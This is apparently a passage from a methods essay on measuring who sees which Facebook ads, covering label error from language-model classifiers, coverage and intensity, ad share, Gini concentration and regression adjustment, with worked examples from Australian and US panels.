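Missed ads can also bias the results if they are not a random selection. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied a language model that labelled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of the non-remote jobs, so a check of the flagged postings would have made it look excellent. But it missed 55 per cent of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed tended to be better paid. The model caught short postings that mentioned remote work at the top but missed long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings are usually for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40 per cent too small. In an ad panel, a model might recognise a bookmaker's odds but miss bingo ads that look like casual games. If women saw more of the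 bingo ads, their measured exposure to gambling ads would be too low.

The Australian check does not give error rates by category or group, so it cannot rule out either problem. The real differences in gambling exposure are probably larger than the measured ones if the errors are similar across groups, but could be larger or smaller if they are not.

Researchers can correct for label error by having people check a sample of the ads each group saw, including ads that the model did not flag. The checkers should not know who saw the ad. In Farahat's study, a reader who could see the salary seemed to judge remote status differently from one who could not, though the evidence was only suggestive. With error rates from such a check, the correction is:

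true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the first example, this correction gives exactly 1 and 2 per cent, but it needs very good estimates of the error rates. A check of 1,000 non-gambling ads should find about 10 false positives, but could by chance find 15. The researchers would then estimate the false positive rate at 1.5 per cent, and their corrected shares would be 0.44 and 1.45 per cent, a ratio of 3.3 rather than 2.

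Newer methods instead use the differences between human and model labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human labels to correct results from a large set of model labels. In the simplest version, the researcher takes the model's figure for a group and adds the average gap between human and model labels in that group's checked sample. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) covers a related method that remains valid however biased the model is, as long as every ad had a known, nonzero chance of being labelled by a human. Using the human labels alone would also avoid the model's bias, but a small sample gives imprecise results. All of these approaches depend on the human labels being right, which is doubtful for a category such as "deceptive".

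### Categories that mix good and bad

Even a perfect label does not show that an ad is harmful. In Ali and colleagues' monthly surveys, participants disliked about half of the clickbait, deceptive and potentially prohibited ads, 44 per cent of the sensitive ones and 29 per cent of the neutral ones. The team used "problematic" for all the categories that participants disliked significantly more than neutral ads. Financial ads make up about 35 per cent of the labels in that group and range from high-interest loans to savings accounts.

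Financial ads account for most of the gender gap that the team found in problematic advertising, with men seeing more. But the count combines harmful financial products with useful ones, so it does not establish the researchers' conclusion that men in the panel saw more of both. Suppose that out of every 100 ads, men see six for savings accounts and one for a high-interest loan, while women see one for savings accounts and two for high-interest loans. Men then see seven financial ads to women's three, but women see twice as many of the harmful kind.

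The same difficulty affects categories that sound beneficial. Ali and colleagues' "opportunity" code covers both scholarships and gig work, and *All Things Unequal* warns that some education and job ads may be predatory. If unemployed people see many ads for courses, they may be hearing about useful training, or dubious colleges may be pursuing them.

A broad category such as "political ads" can also hide differences in who sees ads on each topic. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) used a language model to list the topics in election ads. In Florida, ads about affordable housing went disproportionately to younger audiences and ads about abortion to older ones.

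Splitting the categories would separate different kinds of ads, but leave fewer in each category. The US data contain 1,429 financial ads, or about 11 per active participant, even before loans are separated from savings accounts. False positives also distort comparisons more when a category is rare. If the true shares in the first example were 0.5 and 1 per cent instead of 1 and 2, and the labeller made errors at the same rates, the measured ratio would be 1.31 instead of the true ratio of 2.

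## Coverage and average intensity

Once every ad in a panel has a category, researchers can count how many ads from each category a group sees. In the September 2025 version of their Australian study, Chen and colleagues use two measures. *Coverage* is the proportion of a group's active users who saw at least one ad from the category in a given period. *Average intensity* is the mean number of those ads per active user.

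coverage = active users who saw at least one ad of the category ÷ all active users in the group

average intensity = total ads of the category seen by active users ÷ all active users in the group

The period is seven days, and an active user is anyone who saw at least three ads of any kind in that time.

Suppose ten women are active in a given week. Seven see no gambling ads, two see one each and one sees four. Coverage is 30 per cent. Average intensity is 0.6 ads per woman, because the six ads are averaged over all ten. If the woman who saw four ads had seen 14, coverage would still be 30 per cent but average intensity would be 1.6.

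The three-ad minimum keeps people who barely used Facebook out of the calculation. Someone who saw only one ad all week had almost no chance of seeing one for gambling, so including many such people would lower a group's figures for a reason unrelated to gambling. The rule probably excludes few people, because the team had already discarded browsing sessions with fewer than three ads, and a week with any remaining session will nearly always meet the minimum.

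### Counting people or counting weeks

The data cover two years, or about 100 seven-day windows per person, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they combined the windows. Their definition of coverage refers to a proportion of users, but their chart captions describe it as the probability of seeing at least one ad within a 7-day window. They give average intensity in ads per "active user–week", meaning one person in one week. The figures are therefore almost certainly weekly, not the share of people who saw a gambling ad at any point in the two years. Chen and colleagues could still have calculated these weekly figures in more than one way.

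Suppose a group has three men. Tom is active in 80 weeks and sees gambling ads in 40 of them, Raj is active in 10 weeks and sees them in one, and Luke is active in 10 weeks and sees none. Pooling all the weeks gives coverage of 41 per cent (41 of 100). Averaging the three men's individual rates gives 20 per cent, because Tom's 50 per cent then counts the same as Raj's 10 per cent and Luke's zero.

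Pooling is the more likely method, since the team's regression also treats each person's week as one observation. Pooling gives frequent users more influence. The average panel member has 72 sessions, so they were active in at most about 72 of the 100 weeks, and many people must have been active in far fewer.

If the weeks are pooled, a coverage of 23 per cent among men means that 23 per cent of the weeks recorded for men included a gambling ad, which may differ from the share of men who saw one. About a quarter of the men might see gambling ads every week and the rest never, or every man might see them in about one week out of four. A regulator trying to protect problem gamblers would want to know which is true, but the coverage figure is the same in both cases.

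### Reach and frequency

Advertisers describe their campaigns with a similar pair of numbers. *Reach* is the number of people who saw an ad at least once in a period, often given as a percentage of the target audience. In a paper on video advertising, the IAB (2025) defines average *frequency* as total impressions divided by reach.

Coverage is the panel researcher's version of reach, but average intensity is not the same thing as frequency. According to the Marketing Dictionary, frequency is an average over only those people who saw the ad at least once. Average intensity also includes everyone who saw none. The equivalent of frequency is *conditional intensity*, the mean number of ads among those who saw any:

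conditional intensity = average intensity ÷ coverage

For the ten women above it is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or two ads each.

Average intensity is closer to what media planners call rating points, which are percentage reach multiplied by average frequency. OzTAM's *Terms and definitions*, a glossary for Australian television ratings, divides total rating points by reach to get frequency. An average intensity of 0.58 gambling ads a week corresponds to 58 rating points.

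However, coverage and reach can have different denominators. A media planner who wants to reach men aged 25 to 54 usually counts all of them, including those who never watch television. Coverage leaves out anyone who was not active that week. If half the men in a group are active and 23 per cent of those see a gambling ad, gambling ads have reached only 11.5 per cent of the men. Two groups with equal coverage can therefore differ in reach if one uses Facebook less.

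Media planners separate reach from frequency because a campaign can produce the same number of impressions by reaching many people once or a few people often. A skew between two groups can be split the same way. Average intensity equals coverage multiplied by conditional intensity, so the ratio of the groups' average intensities equals the ratio of their coverages multiplied by the ratio of their conditional intensities. We can use this to work out how much of the gap comes from seeing the ads in more weeks and how much from seeing more of them in those weeks.

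### Exposure in the Australian panel

The table gives the main comparisons that Chen and colleagues report, before any adjustment for other traits. The conditional intensities follow from their figures.

| Category | Groups compared | Coverage | Average intensity | Conditional intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Men / women | 23% / 13% | 0.58 / 0.30 | 2.5 / 2.3 |
| Gambling | Left school early / postgraduates | 34% / 15% | 1.38 / 0.29 | 4.1 / 1.9 |
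| Gambling | Job seekers / full-time workers | 37% / 18% | 1.40 / 0.38 | 3.8 / 2.1 |
| Alcohol | Men / women | 32% / 21% | 1.02 / 0.47 | 3.2 / 2.3 |
| Politics | Men / women | 57% / 46% | 2.89 / 1.80 | 5.1 / 3.9 |

Dividing the first group's figure by the second's splits each gap into its two parts:

| Category | Groups compared | Average intensity ratio | Coverage ratio | Conditional intensity ratio |
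|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Men to women | 1.93 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Gambling | Left school early to postgraduates | 4.76 | 2.27 | 2.10 |
| Gambling | Job seekers to full-time workers | 3.68 | 2.06 | 1.79 |
| Alcohol | Men to women | 2.17 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Politics | Men to women | 1.61 | 1.24 | 1.30 |

Men saw nearly twice as many gambling ads as women, and almost all of that gap comes from coverage. Men saw gambling ads in more of their weeks, but in a week with any at all, a man and a woman saw about the same number. (The published figures are rounded, so the true conditional ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2.)

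The schooling gap is much larger, and coverage and intensity contribute roughly equally to it. People who left school early saw gambling ads in 2.3 times as many of their weeks as postgraduates, and saw twice as many of them in those weeks. Measuring coverage alone would miss the difference in intensity. Comparing the two ends of the education scale also tends to produce a bigger gap than comparing neighbouring groups. The gap between job seekers and full-time workers has a similar make-up.

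Alcohol ads skewed towards men and middle-aged people. Average intensity was 1.21 ads a week among people aged 45 to 54, 0.69 among those aged 65 to 74 and 0.38 among those aged 75 and over. Education and party preference made little difference.

Exposure to political ads rose steadily with age, reaching 69 per cent coverage and an average of 4.47 ads a week in the oldest group. Job seekers saw an average of 4.79 a week, compared with 1.90 for full-time workers. People who named a preferred party saw more political ads than those who named none.

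Coverage ratios for a common category such as politics look small partly because coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent. Women's coverage for political ads was 46 per cent, so men's could not have been more than 2.2 times as high. For gambling, where women's coverage was 13 per cent, the ratio could have reached 7.7. The coverage ratios alone therefore do not show that gambling ads are more skewed by gender than political ads, although in this case average intensity also differs more by gender for gambling ads.

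For education and career ads, Chen and colleagues discuss the results only in words. They find coverage and intensity broadly consistent across groups, with modest differences by gender, education and income, and name job seekers as a group with high coverage. The scales of their charts give a rough idea of the size of the differences. The scale for average intensity runs to four ads a week by gender and eight by employment status, so at least one employment group, presumably job seekers, probably saw about twice as many of these ads as the average man or woman. The scale by income runs to seven, which suggests that at least one income bracket was also well above average and that the differences by income may be more than modest.

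### When one group sees more ads of every kind

Both measures depend on how many ads people see in total. Suppose gambling ads are 1 per cent of the ads shown to each of two groups, but members of one group see 20 ads a week and members of the other see 60. If each ad is an independent draw, the chance of seeing at least one gambling ad is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − gambling share)^(ads per week)

This gives coverage of 18 per cent for the light users, whose average intensity is 0.2, and 45 per cent for the heavy users, whose average intensity is 0.6. The heavy users therefore have 2.5 times the coverage and three times the average intensity, even though nobody favoured either group in showing gambling ads.

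The conditional intensities are much closer, at 1.1 and 1.3. So when a category is rare, a difference in total ads shows up mainly as a difference in coverage. The gender gap in gambling ads has the same pattern, so splitting it into coverage and conditional intensity cannot rule out that the men in the panel simply saw more ads overall.

If men saw nearly twice as many ads of every kind, they should also have seen nearly twice as many for education and careers, but Chen and colleagues found only a modest gender difference in that category. Volume alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gender gap, unless education and career ads made up a larger share of what women saw.

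The case is weaker for job seekers. They saw 3.7 times as many gambling ads as full-time workers, 2.5 times as many political ads, and probably many more education and career ads. People without a job may spend more time on Facebook during the day, particularly on a computer. But heavier use would raise all three figures equally, so it probably explains only part of the gambling gap. The team's regression also still shows a gap after controlling for the total number of ads each person saw.

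The missing phone data also lower measured coverage. If a woman sees 60 Facebook ads a week, 40 of them on her phone, the panel records only 20. If each ad has a 1 per cent chance of being for gambling, her chance of counting towards coverage is 18 per cent when it should be 45. If the women in the panel do more of their browsing on phones than the men do, the published figures understate women's exposure relative to men's.

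Ali and colleagues remove the effect of volume by measuring each category as a fraction of all the ads a person saw. This fraction suits questions about how the platform or its advertisers treat different groups, but average intensity is better for measuring how often people trying to stop betting see a bookmaker's offer.

### The length of the window

Coverage also depends on the length of the period, because people have more chances to see an ad in a month than in a week. If weekly coverage is 23 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women, and every week is independent of the last, coverage over several weeks is:

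coverage over n weeks = 1 − (1 − weekly coverage)^n

The next table applies this formula to the gambling figures, assuming that everyone is active every week.

| Window | Men's coverage | Women's coverage | Coverage ratio | Conditional intensity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 23% | 13% | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 4 weeks | 65% | 43% | 1.52 | 1.27 |
| 12 weeks | 96% | 81% | 1.18 | 1.64 |
| 1 year | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 | 1.93 |

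Over a year, nearly everyone sees at least one gambling ad, so the coverage gap disappears. The gap in average intensity stays the same whatever the window, with men seeing 1.93 times as many gambling ads as women. But as the window lengthens, more of that gap comes from conditional intensity and less from coverage. The finding that the gender gap comes almost entirely from coverage therefore applies to a one-week window and might not hold for a longer one.

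A person's exposure in one week is not independent of their exposure in another. A man who bets on football probably sees bookmakers' ads week after week, while his neighbour may go months without one. If the same 23 per cent of men and 13 per cent of women saw gambling ads every week and nobody else ever did, coverage would stay at 23 and 13 per cent however long the window, and the ratio would stay at 1.77. The true figures are probably somewhere between this extreme and those in the table.

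Researchers could settle this by recalculating coverage for windows of, say, one, four and twelve weeks, since the panel's records follow the same people for up to two years. If coverage barely rose as the windows got longer, that would suggest that gambling ads go repeatedly to the same minority. Researchers would also have to decide whether to change the definition of an active user. Three ads in a week is already a low threshold, and keeping it at three over twelve weeks would bring in many light users who have little chance of seeing any given category of ad.

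For the same reason, a monthly coverage figure from one study should not be compared with a weekly figure from another. Average intensities are easier to compare because dividing a monthly figure by the number of weeks gives an approximate weekly one.

### One heavy viewer in a small group

Average intensity has no upper limit, so one person can raise it a great deal. The panel's 34 job seekers have an average intensity of 1.40 gambling ads a week, compared with 0.38 for full-time workers. If everyone counts equally and 33 of the job seekers saw gambling ads at the full-time workers' rate, the remaining person would have to see 35 a week to bring the group's average up to 1.40. That number is high but possible, since the participant who donated 25,788 ads in 2022 averaged about 500 ads a week, and 35 would be only 7 per cent of them.

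Coverage depends less on any one person when everyone counts equally. One person among 34 can then change it by at most 3 percentage points, so a single heavy viewer could not explain why coverage was 37 per cent among job seekers and 18 per cent among full-time workers.

But pooling the weeks removes this protection. Suppose one job seeker was active in all 100 weeks, saw gambling ads in every one of them and averaged 4.8 a week. The other 33 were active in 10 weeks each and had the same coverage and average intensity as the full-time workers. The group then has 430 active weeks, of which the one heavy user supplies 100. Its pooled coverage is:

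(100 × 100% + 330 × 18%) ÷ 430 = 37%

Its average intensity is:

(100 × 4.8 + 330 × 0.38) ÷ 430 = 1.4

These match the published figures for job seekers, although 33 of the 34 people in the example are no more exposed than anyone with a full-time job. The two averages can't rule out that one person accounts for the whole gap, though that would be surprising and there is no evidence that the real panel looks like this. The same caution applies to the figures for the 45 people who left school early.

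The median, the usual remedy for extreme values, doesn't help here because most active weeks contain no gambling ads, so it is zero for every group in the gambling comparisons. A better check is to recalculate each group's figures with one person left out at a time. If removing any single job seeker brought the average down from 1.40 to near 0.38, the gap would reflect that person's exposure rather than a pattern among job seekers. Researchers could also cap the number of ads counted from any one week, or weight each person equally regardless of how many weeks they were active.

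### Ads per capture in Citizen Browser

The Markup counted ads differently for its American panel, Citizen Browser. More than 2,500 paid members across the country took part between December 2020 and February 2021, and an app recorded their feeds automatically. Each capture contained whatever the feed displayed when the app ran, according to *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer*, The Markup's account of the method as reposted by The Living Library.

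The app ran several times a day and collected about 10 to 20 posts from the top of the news feed each time. Micha Gorelick, a data scientist who consulted on the project, devised a measure called *ads per capture*, which is the average number of posts in a capture that are ads:

ads per capture = total ads captured ÷ number of captures

Women had 2.19 ads per capture and men 2.08, a difference of about 5 per cent. States differed more. Georgia and Pennsylvania had the most, at just under 2.4, about a quarter more than Iowa, Connecticut, Louisiana and Wisconsin, which had the fewest, at around 1.9. By age, people from 25 to 34 had the most ads per capture and people from 45 to 54 the fewest. By race, Black panellists had the most, and white panellists and those of two or more races had the fewest. The difference between Democratic and Republican voters was negligible.

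Ads per capture measures how densely Facebook fills a feed with ads of all kinds. Unlike average intensity, it does not depend on how long people spend scrolling. Someone who looks at 20 posts a day and someone who looks at 200 can have the same ads per capture, although the second person probably sees about ten times as many ads. It also does not distinguish between ad categories. Men could see twice as many gambling ads as women, as in the Australian panel, while women had slightly more ads per capture overall.

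The measure also assumes that captures contain about the same number of posts. If 15 per cent of posts are ads, an extra 0.7 posts per capture would add about 0.11 ads, which is the whole gap between women and men. Dividing the number of ads by the number of posts captured would have avoided this problem.

The gap between states may be less reliable than its size suggests. The Markup left out groups below 1 per cent of the panel, but a state just above that limit would have only about 26 panellists. With many small groups, the highest and lowest rates will differ noticeably by chance even if the true rates are equal. Gender divides the panel into two large groups, so the gender gap, though smaller, may be more reliable.

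For part of the period, Georgia was the only state where Facebook allowed political ads, which could have added to the number of ads in people's feeds there. But Pennsylvania had nearly as many ads per capture without that exception, so political ads are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Facebook spokesperson Tom Channick objected that the panel had too few participants to accurately reflect the full breadth of ads on the platform. That is a fair criticism of the figures for small states. It is less convincing for gender, because a panel of 2,500 is large enough to estimate averages for women and men, provided its members resemble other users. The panel's makeup is a bigger concern than its size. The Markup was also counting ads, which takes a much smaller sample than cataloguing every kind of ad on Facebook.

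The Markup declined to say why some groups saw more ads. Its groups overlap, since a panellist can be both Black and a resident of Georgia, and it did not separate the effect of one trait from another. The captured ads also did not include Facebook's information about how advertisers had targeted them. Aaron Rieke of Upturn, an American advocacy group, told The Markup his best guess was that Facebook used virtually all the data it had to choose ads, including demographics, location, interests and activity elsewhere on the web. With so many correlated inputs, he was not surprised by large demographic skews. His guess is plausible, but a count of ads per capture cannot test it. Advertisers might have bid more for people in Georgia, Facebook might have put more ad slots in their feeds, or the panellists there might have been people advertisers everywhere wanted to reach.

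## Share of all ads seen, and how concentrated exposure is

*Ad share* is the fraction of all the ads a person saw that belong to one category:

ad share = ads of the category the person saw ÷ all ads the person saw

Suppose Nadia sees 50 ads in a week, 5 of them deceptive, and Carl sees 500, 20 of them deceptive. Deceptive ads make up 10 per cent of the ads Nadia sees and only 4 per cent of the ads Carl sees, but Carl sees four times as many of them.

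Dividing by the total removes the effect of time spent on the platform. Someone who scrolls for twice as long sees roughly twice as many ads of every kind, so the share stays about the same. Gaps in the record also distort shares less than counts. If a plugin misses half of a woman's ads because she was on her phone, her count halves, but her share is still right as long as the missing ads had the same mix as the recorded ones. The US panel depends on this because the team coded at most 200 ads per person per month, which lowers the heaviest users' counts but leaves their shares roughly intact.

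The adjustment may be incomplete. A platform that avoids repeating an advertiser's ads has to go further down its list for someone who scrolls for hours, and those lower-ranked ads may be of a different kind.

Ad share hides people like Carl. A group that spends a lot of time on Facebook can have an ordinary share of scam ads and still see far more scams than anyone else. Each measure therefore suits a different question:

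| Measure | Question it answers | Effect of doubling a person's time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How likely is a member of the group to see any ads of this kind? | Rises |
| Average intensity | How many do they see? | Doubles |
| Ad share | How much of what they see is of this kind? | None, if the mix stays the same |

### How dividing by volume changes a gap

A study of web tracking shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Exposed*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) recorded a month of browsing by more than 1,100 American adults. They counted trackers, pieces of code that collect data about a website's visitors, often for advertising. They then compared each person's total with the average number of trackers per visit.

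People with a college degree encountered about 12,600 more ad trackers in the month than people with no education beyond high school. Most of that gap came from graduates browsing more, since they encountered only 0.5 more trackers per visit, against an average of 5. The age gap remained when measured per visit, with people over 65 encountering 2.8 more ad trackers than people under 25. Asian users encountered 1.2 fewer ad trackers per visit than white users, although the two groups had similar totals.

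One result changed direction depending on whether it was measured as a count or a share, and both versions are correct. Shen and colleagues calculated how much of each person's browsing was visible to the company that could see the most of it, usually Google. That company could see about 1,400 more visits by people over 65 than by people under 25, but the share of browsing it could see was nearly 7 percentage points lower for the older group.

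Exposure shares have been useful for studying ordinary posts as well as ads. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) puts the political share of content users could have seen at around 18 per cent, and higher for older users. In the Australian panel, older people also saw more political ads, but that finding was based on the number of ads seen, so more time on Facebook could explain part of it.

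### Shares in the US panel

Ali and colleagues calculated each ad category's share of what each of their 132 active participants saw, then averaged the shares, giving every participant equal weight regardless of how many ads they had seen. On average, problematic ads (potentially prohibited, deceptive, clickbait or sensitive) made up 12 per cent of the ads a participant saw, and neutral ads made up 71 per cent.

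To compare groups, the team fitted a linear model, which starts from one kind of person and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each trait. The baseline person is a white, non-Hispanic man born in 1980 or later who has no college degree. For problematic ads, the model in percentage points is:

predicted share = 12 − 6.4 (if a woman) + 5.1 (if born before 1980) + 2.5 (if Black) − 0.2 (if Asian) + 2.3 (if Hispanic) + 1.0 (if a graduate)

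A man who matches the baseline except that he was born before 1980 has a predicted share of 17.1 per cent. A woman who matches it except for her gender has 5.6 per cent, and an older woman 10.7 per cent. Adding the amounts like this assumes that the age gap is the same for men and women. (The baseline of 12 per cent matches the panel's average only by coincidence.)

The team fitted the same model to each type of problematic ad. The next table gives the baseline person's share and the main differences from it, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

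| Category | Baseline share | Women | Born before 1980 | Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problematic ads | 12.0 | −6.4* | +5.1* | +2.5 |
| Sensitive: financial | 7.0 | −4.5* | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Sensitive: other | 2.0 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Clickbait | 1.2 | −0.8 | +1.7* | +1.3* |
| Deceptive | 0.8 | −0.5 | +1.1* | +0.6 |
| Potentially prohibited | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.3* | −0.1 |

Financial ads, some harmful and some useful, account for 4.5 of the 6.4 points by which women's share was lower, so the gender gap says little about who sees more harmful advertising. The age gap is more worrying because over half of it comes from clickbait and deceptive ads. (The paper's text puts the age gap in clickbait at 1.3 points, but its table has 1.7, and only 1.7 makes the column add up.)

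Some of these differences are small in percentage points but large relative to the baseline. A Black man who otherwise matches the baseline has a predicted clickbait share of 2.5 per cent, about double the baseline person's. For deceptive ads, being born before 1980 more than doubles the predicted share.

The clickbait result for Black participants is much less certain than the main gender and age gaps. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2 points. The team also tested six traits in six models, and about two of those 36 comparisons would reach significance by chance even if the groups did not differ. For all problematic ads together, the interval for Black participants runs from 1 point fewer to 6 points more. The paper's abstract lists minority groups among those especially likely to see problematic ads, but in the analysis of all ads, the support for that claim comes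 mainly from the clickbait result.

Ads for jobs, housing and education ("opportunity" ads) also made up a larger share of the ads Black participants saw. The baseline share was 4.5 per cent, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for Black participants and 3.4 points higher for graduates.

The gender and age gaps hardly changed when the team added participants' awareness of Facebook's privacy settings to the model. This suggests that the gaps don't arise mainly because some groups know more about the settings and use them to change their ads. All these figures include every ad, however it was targeted, so they show who saw more of a category but not whether advertisers or Facebook caused the difference.

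### Differences within groups

The share of ads that were problematic varied widely between participants. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 8 percentage points, larger than the gap between older and younger participants. The median share was 10 per cent, but some people's was more than three times that.

In the team's pilot, the mix of ads varied widely between participants. In *All Things Unequal*, Ali and colleagues describe one participant whose ads were about 97 per cent neutral and another whose ads were about 40 per cent neutral. For a third participant, about one ad in four was clickbait, compared with an average of one in 35.

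Some of this spread is noise. If 12 per cent of the ads Facebook shows someone are problematic, the share in a record of 30 ads could easily be 6 or 18 per cent. For a participant with 250 coded ads, about the average in the US panel, the usual error is 2 percentage points. Noise therefore explains some of the extreme values among light users but not most of the variation.

Demographics don't explain most of the variation in problematic share either. Combining the model's coefficients with group sizes suggests that the six traits account for roughly a quarter of it, an approximation that treats the traits as unrelated to each other. That figure is probably too high, because six traits would seem to explain about 5 per cent of the variation among 132 people by chance. In the tracking study by Shen and colleagues, gender, race, education and age together explained less than 8 per cent of the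 variation between people, whether the researchers used totals or rates, and individual browsing habits mattered much more.

A group average can be accurate and still describe few of the group's members. For example, problematic ads could make up an average of 12 per cent of the ads people see in each of two groups. In the first, everyone's share is 12 per cent. In the second, nine people in ten have a share of 8 per cent and the tenth has 48 per cent. Comparing the averages would show no skew, although nearly half the ads seen by one person in ten in the second group are problematic.

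### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally a country's income is distributed, and it works equally well for ads. It is 0 when everyone receives the same number and approaches 1 when one person receives them all. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, give a convenient formula:

Gini = (2 × the sum of rank × fraction − n − 1) ÷ n

Here n is the number of people. Each person's fraction is their share of all the ads seen in the category, and ranks run from 1 for the person who saw the fewest to n for the person who saw the most.

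Say five people see ten deceptive ads between them:

| Person | Ads | Fraction of the ten | Rank | Rank × fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fay | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gus | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Hana | 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Ivan | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The last column adds up to 4.2, so the Gini coefficient is (2 × 4.2 − 5 − 1) ÷ 5, or 0.48. If Ivan had seen seven of the ads, Hana three and the others none, it would be 0.68. The maximum for five people is 0.8, reached when one person sees every ad, but for a panel of 132 it is above 0.99.

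In the US panel, the coefficient was 0.48 for neutral ads, about 0.6 for healthcare and opportunity ads, and 0.69 for deceptive ads, the highest of any category. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80 per cent of the deceptive ad impressions, compared with 60 for the same share of neutral ad impressions.

Ali and colleagues calculated these coefficients from the number of impressions each person received rather than from shares. Even neutral ads are unequally distributed on this measure, largely because some people use Facebook much more than others, so the team uses 0.48 as the baseline instead of 0. Because impression counts depend on use, the 36 people may also include heavy users like Carl, whose share of deceptive ads is ordinary. In the pilot, the team calculated the coefficient from shares, which removes the effect of differences in use, and potentially harmful ads were still much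 more concentrated than neutral ones.

### Why rare ads look concentrated

Exposure to a rare category of ad will look concentrated even if the ads are shown at random. If 132 people see 50 such ads in total, at least 82 of them see none. Criminologists face the same problem when they measure whether a few streets account for most crime. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, point out that New York has about 120,000 street segments (one side of a block) and 300 homicides a year. Even if no two homicides happened on the same segment, 0.25 per cent of the segments would account for all of them.

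Bernasco and Steenbeek show that the Gini coefficient can rise even when nothing has changed about where crime tends to happen. If ten places have one crime each, the coefficient is 0. If half the crimes are then deleted at random, it rises to 0.5.

The US team coded about 156 neutral ads per participant but only four deceptive ones, so part of the difference between 0.48 and 0.69 must come from the rarity of deceptive ads. A rough estimate of that part assumes that the total number of ads seen varies between people as much as the number of neutral ads does, and that every ad has the same chance of belonging to a given category, whoever sees it. It models the totals with a gamma distribution and the number of ads in each category with a Poisson distribution. The table compares the result with the published coefficients.

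| Category | Coded ads per participant | Gini coefficient | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 4.1 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Potentially prohibited | 1.9 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Clickbait | 9.0 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Sensitive: financial | 10.8 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Sensitive: other | 4.8 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Rarity accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.21 gap between deceptive and neutral ads, and the rest appears to be real. But adjusting for rarity changes the order of the categories. Potentially prohibited ads have the second-highest coefficient, but they exceed the chance figure by the least. Deceptive ads are no more concentrated than clickbait or financial ads after the adjustment. The true differences are probably a little smaller, because the published coefficients count repeat showings of the same ad to the same person and the chance calculation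 does not.

Researchers with access to the panel data could test whether exposure is more concentrated than chance would produce. Chalfin and colleagues did this for crime by scattering crimes across street segments at random and comparing the result with the real pattern. Most crimes in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia were still concentrated, but less than earlier studies had suggested. For ads, a researcher should keep each person's total number of ads fixed, shuffle the category labels among all the ads in the panel, and recalculate the Gini coefficient. Repeating this a thousand times would give the range of coefficients to expect by chance. In each shuffle, all showings of one ad to one person should get the same label, so that repeats aren't mistaken for concentration.

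Researchers can also estimate each person's underlying rate of exposure, since someone who saw no deceptive ads in three months may have missed them by chance. Prieto Curiel and Bishop (2016), in *A measure of the concentration of rare events*, did this for burglaries in nearly 40,000 Dutch households. The Gini coefficient was 0.94 for the raw counts but 0.76 for the estimated rates. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues, in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, estimate the rates by fitting gamma and Poisson distributions like those above to the counts. In their simulations, a few hundred events were enough to come close to the true concentration, so the approach may work for a category with 542 coded ads. With either method, heavy use would still appear as concentration unless the researcher also adjusted for the total number of ads each person saw.

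None of these corrections shows whether the same people keep receiving the ads. Chalfin and colleagues discuss a method that ranks streets by one year's crime and then counts the next year's crime on the top-ranked streets. They object that it measures something other than concentration, but applied to ads, it could show whether exposure persists. A researcher could identify the 36 people who saw the most deceptive ads in their first month and follow them through the next two. If their early exposure was mostly luck, their share of the deceptive ads would fall back towards their share of all ads. If it stayed near its original level, the researcher would have found a group of people who keep seeing deceptive ads.

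## Comparing groups with other traits held fixed

Suppose men see an average of 0.6 gambling ads a week and women 0.3, whatever their work. If 80 per cent of a panel's job seekers are men, the job seekers' average is:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 ads a week

If full-time workers are half men and half women, their average is 0.45. Job seekers seem to see 20 per cent more gambling ads than full-time workers, although losing a job would not change what anyone sees. The gap is a *mix effect*, meaning that it comes entirely from the different mix of men and women in the two groups.

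A difference in gender mix can also hide a real gap. Suppose job seekers see 20 per cent more gambling ads than full-time workers of the same gender (0.72 for men and 0.36 for women), but only 30 per cent of job seekers are men. The job seekers' average is then 0.47, barely above the full-time workers' 0.45.

To hold gender fixed, a researcher can compare job-seeking men with men in full-time work, and do the same for women. But the Australian panel records six traits, with two main genders, seven age ranges, twelve income brackets, four levels of education, five kinds of employment status and five party preferences. These make 16,800 combinations for only 891 people, so most combinations are empty. Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression, which estimates a ratio for each group and assumes that the ratios for different traits multiply.

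Gender alone cannot explain the panel's gap in gambling ads between job seekers and full-time workers. Men averaged 0.58 gambling ads a week, so even an all-male group would be expected to average about that many, but the job seekers averaged 1.40. A combination of gender, age, schooling and income might explain more of the gap.

### How the Australian model works

The data for the regression have one row for each week in which a person was active. The row holds the number of gambling ads the person saw that week, the total number of ads they saw, and their six traits, which stay the same from week to week. The model is:

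expected gambling ads = total ads seen × baseline rate × gender ratio × age ratio × income ratio × education ratio × employment ratio × party ratio

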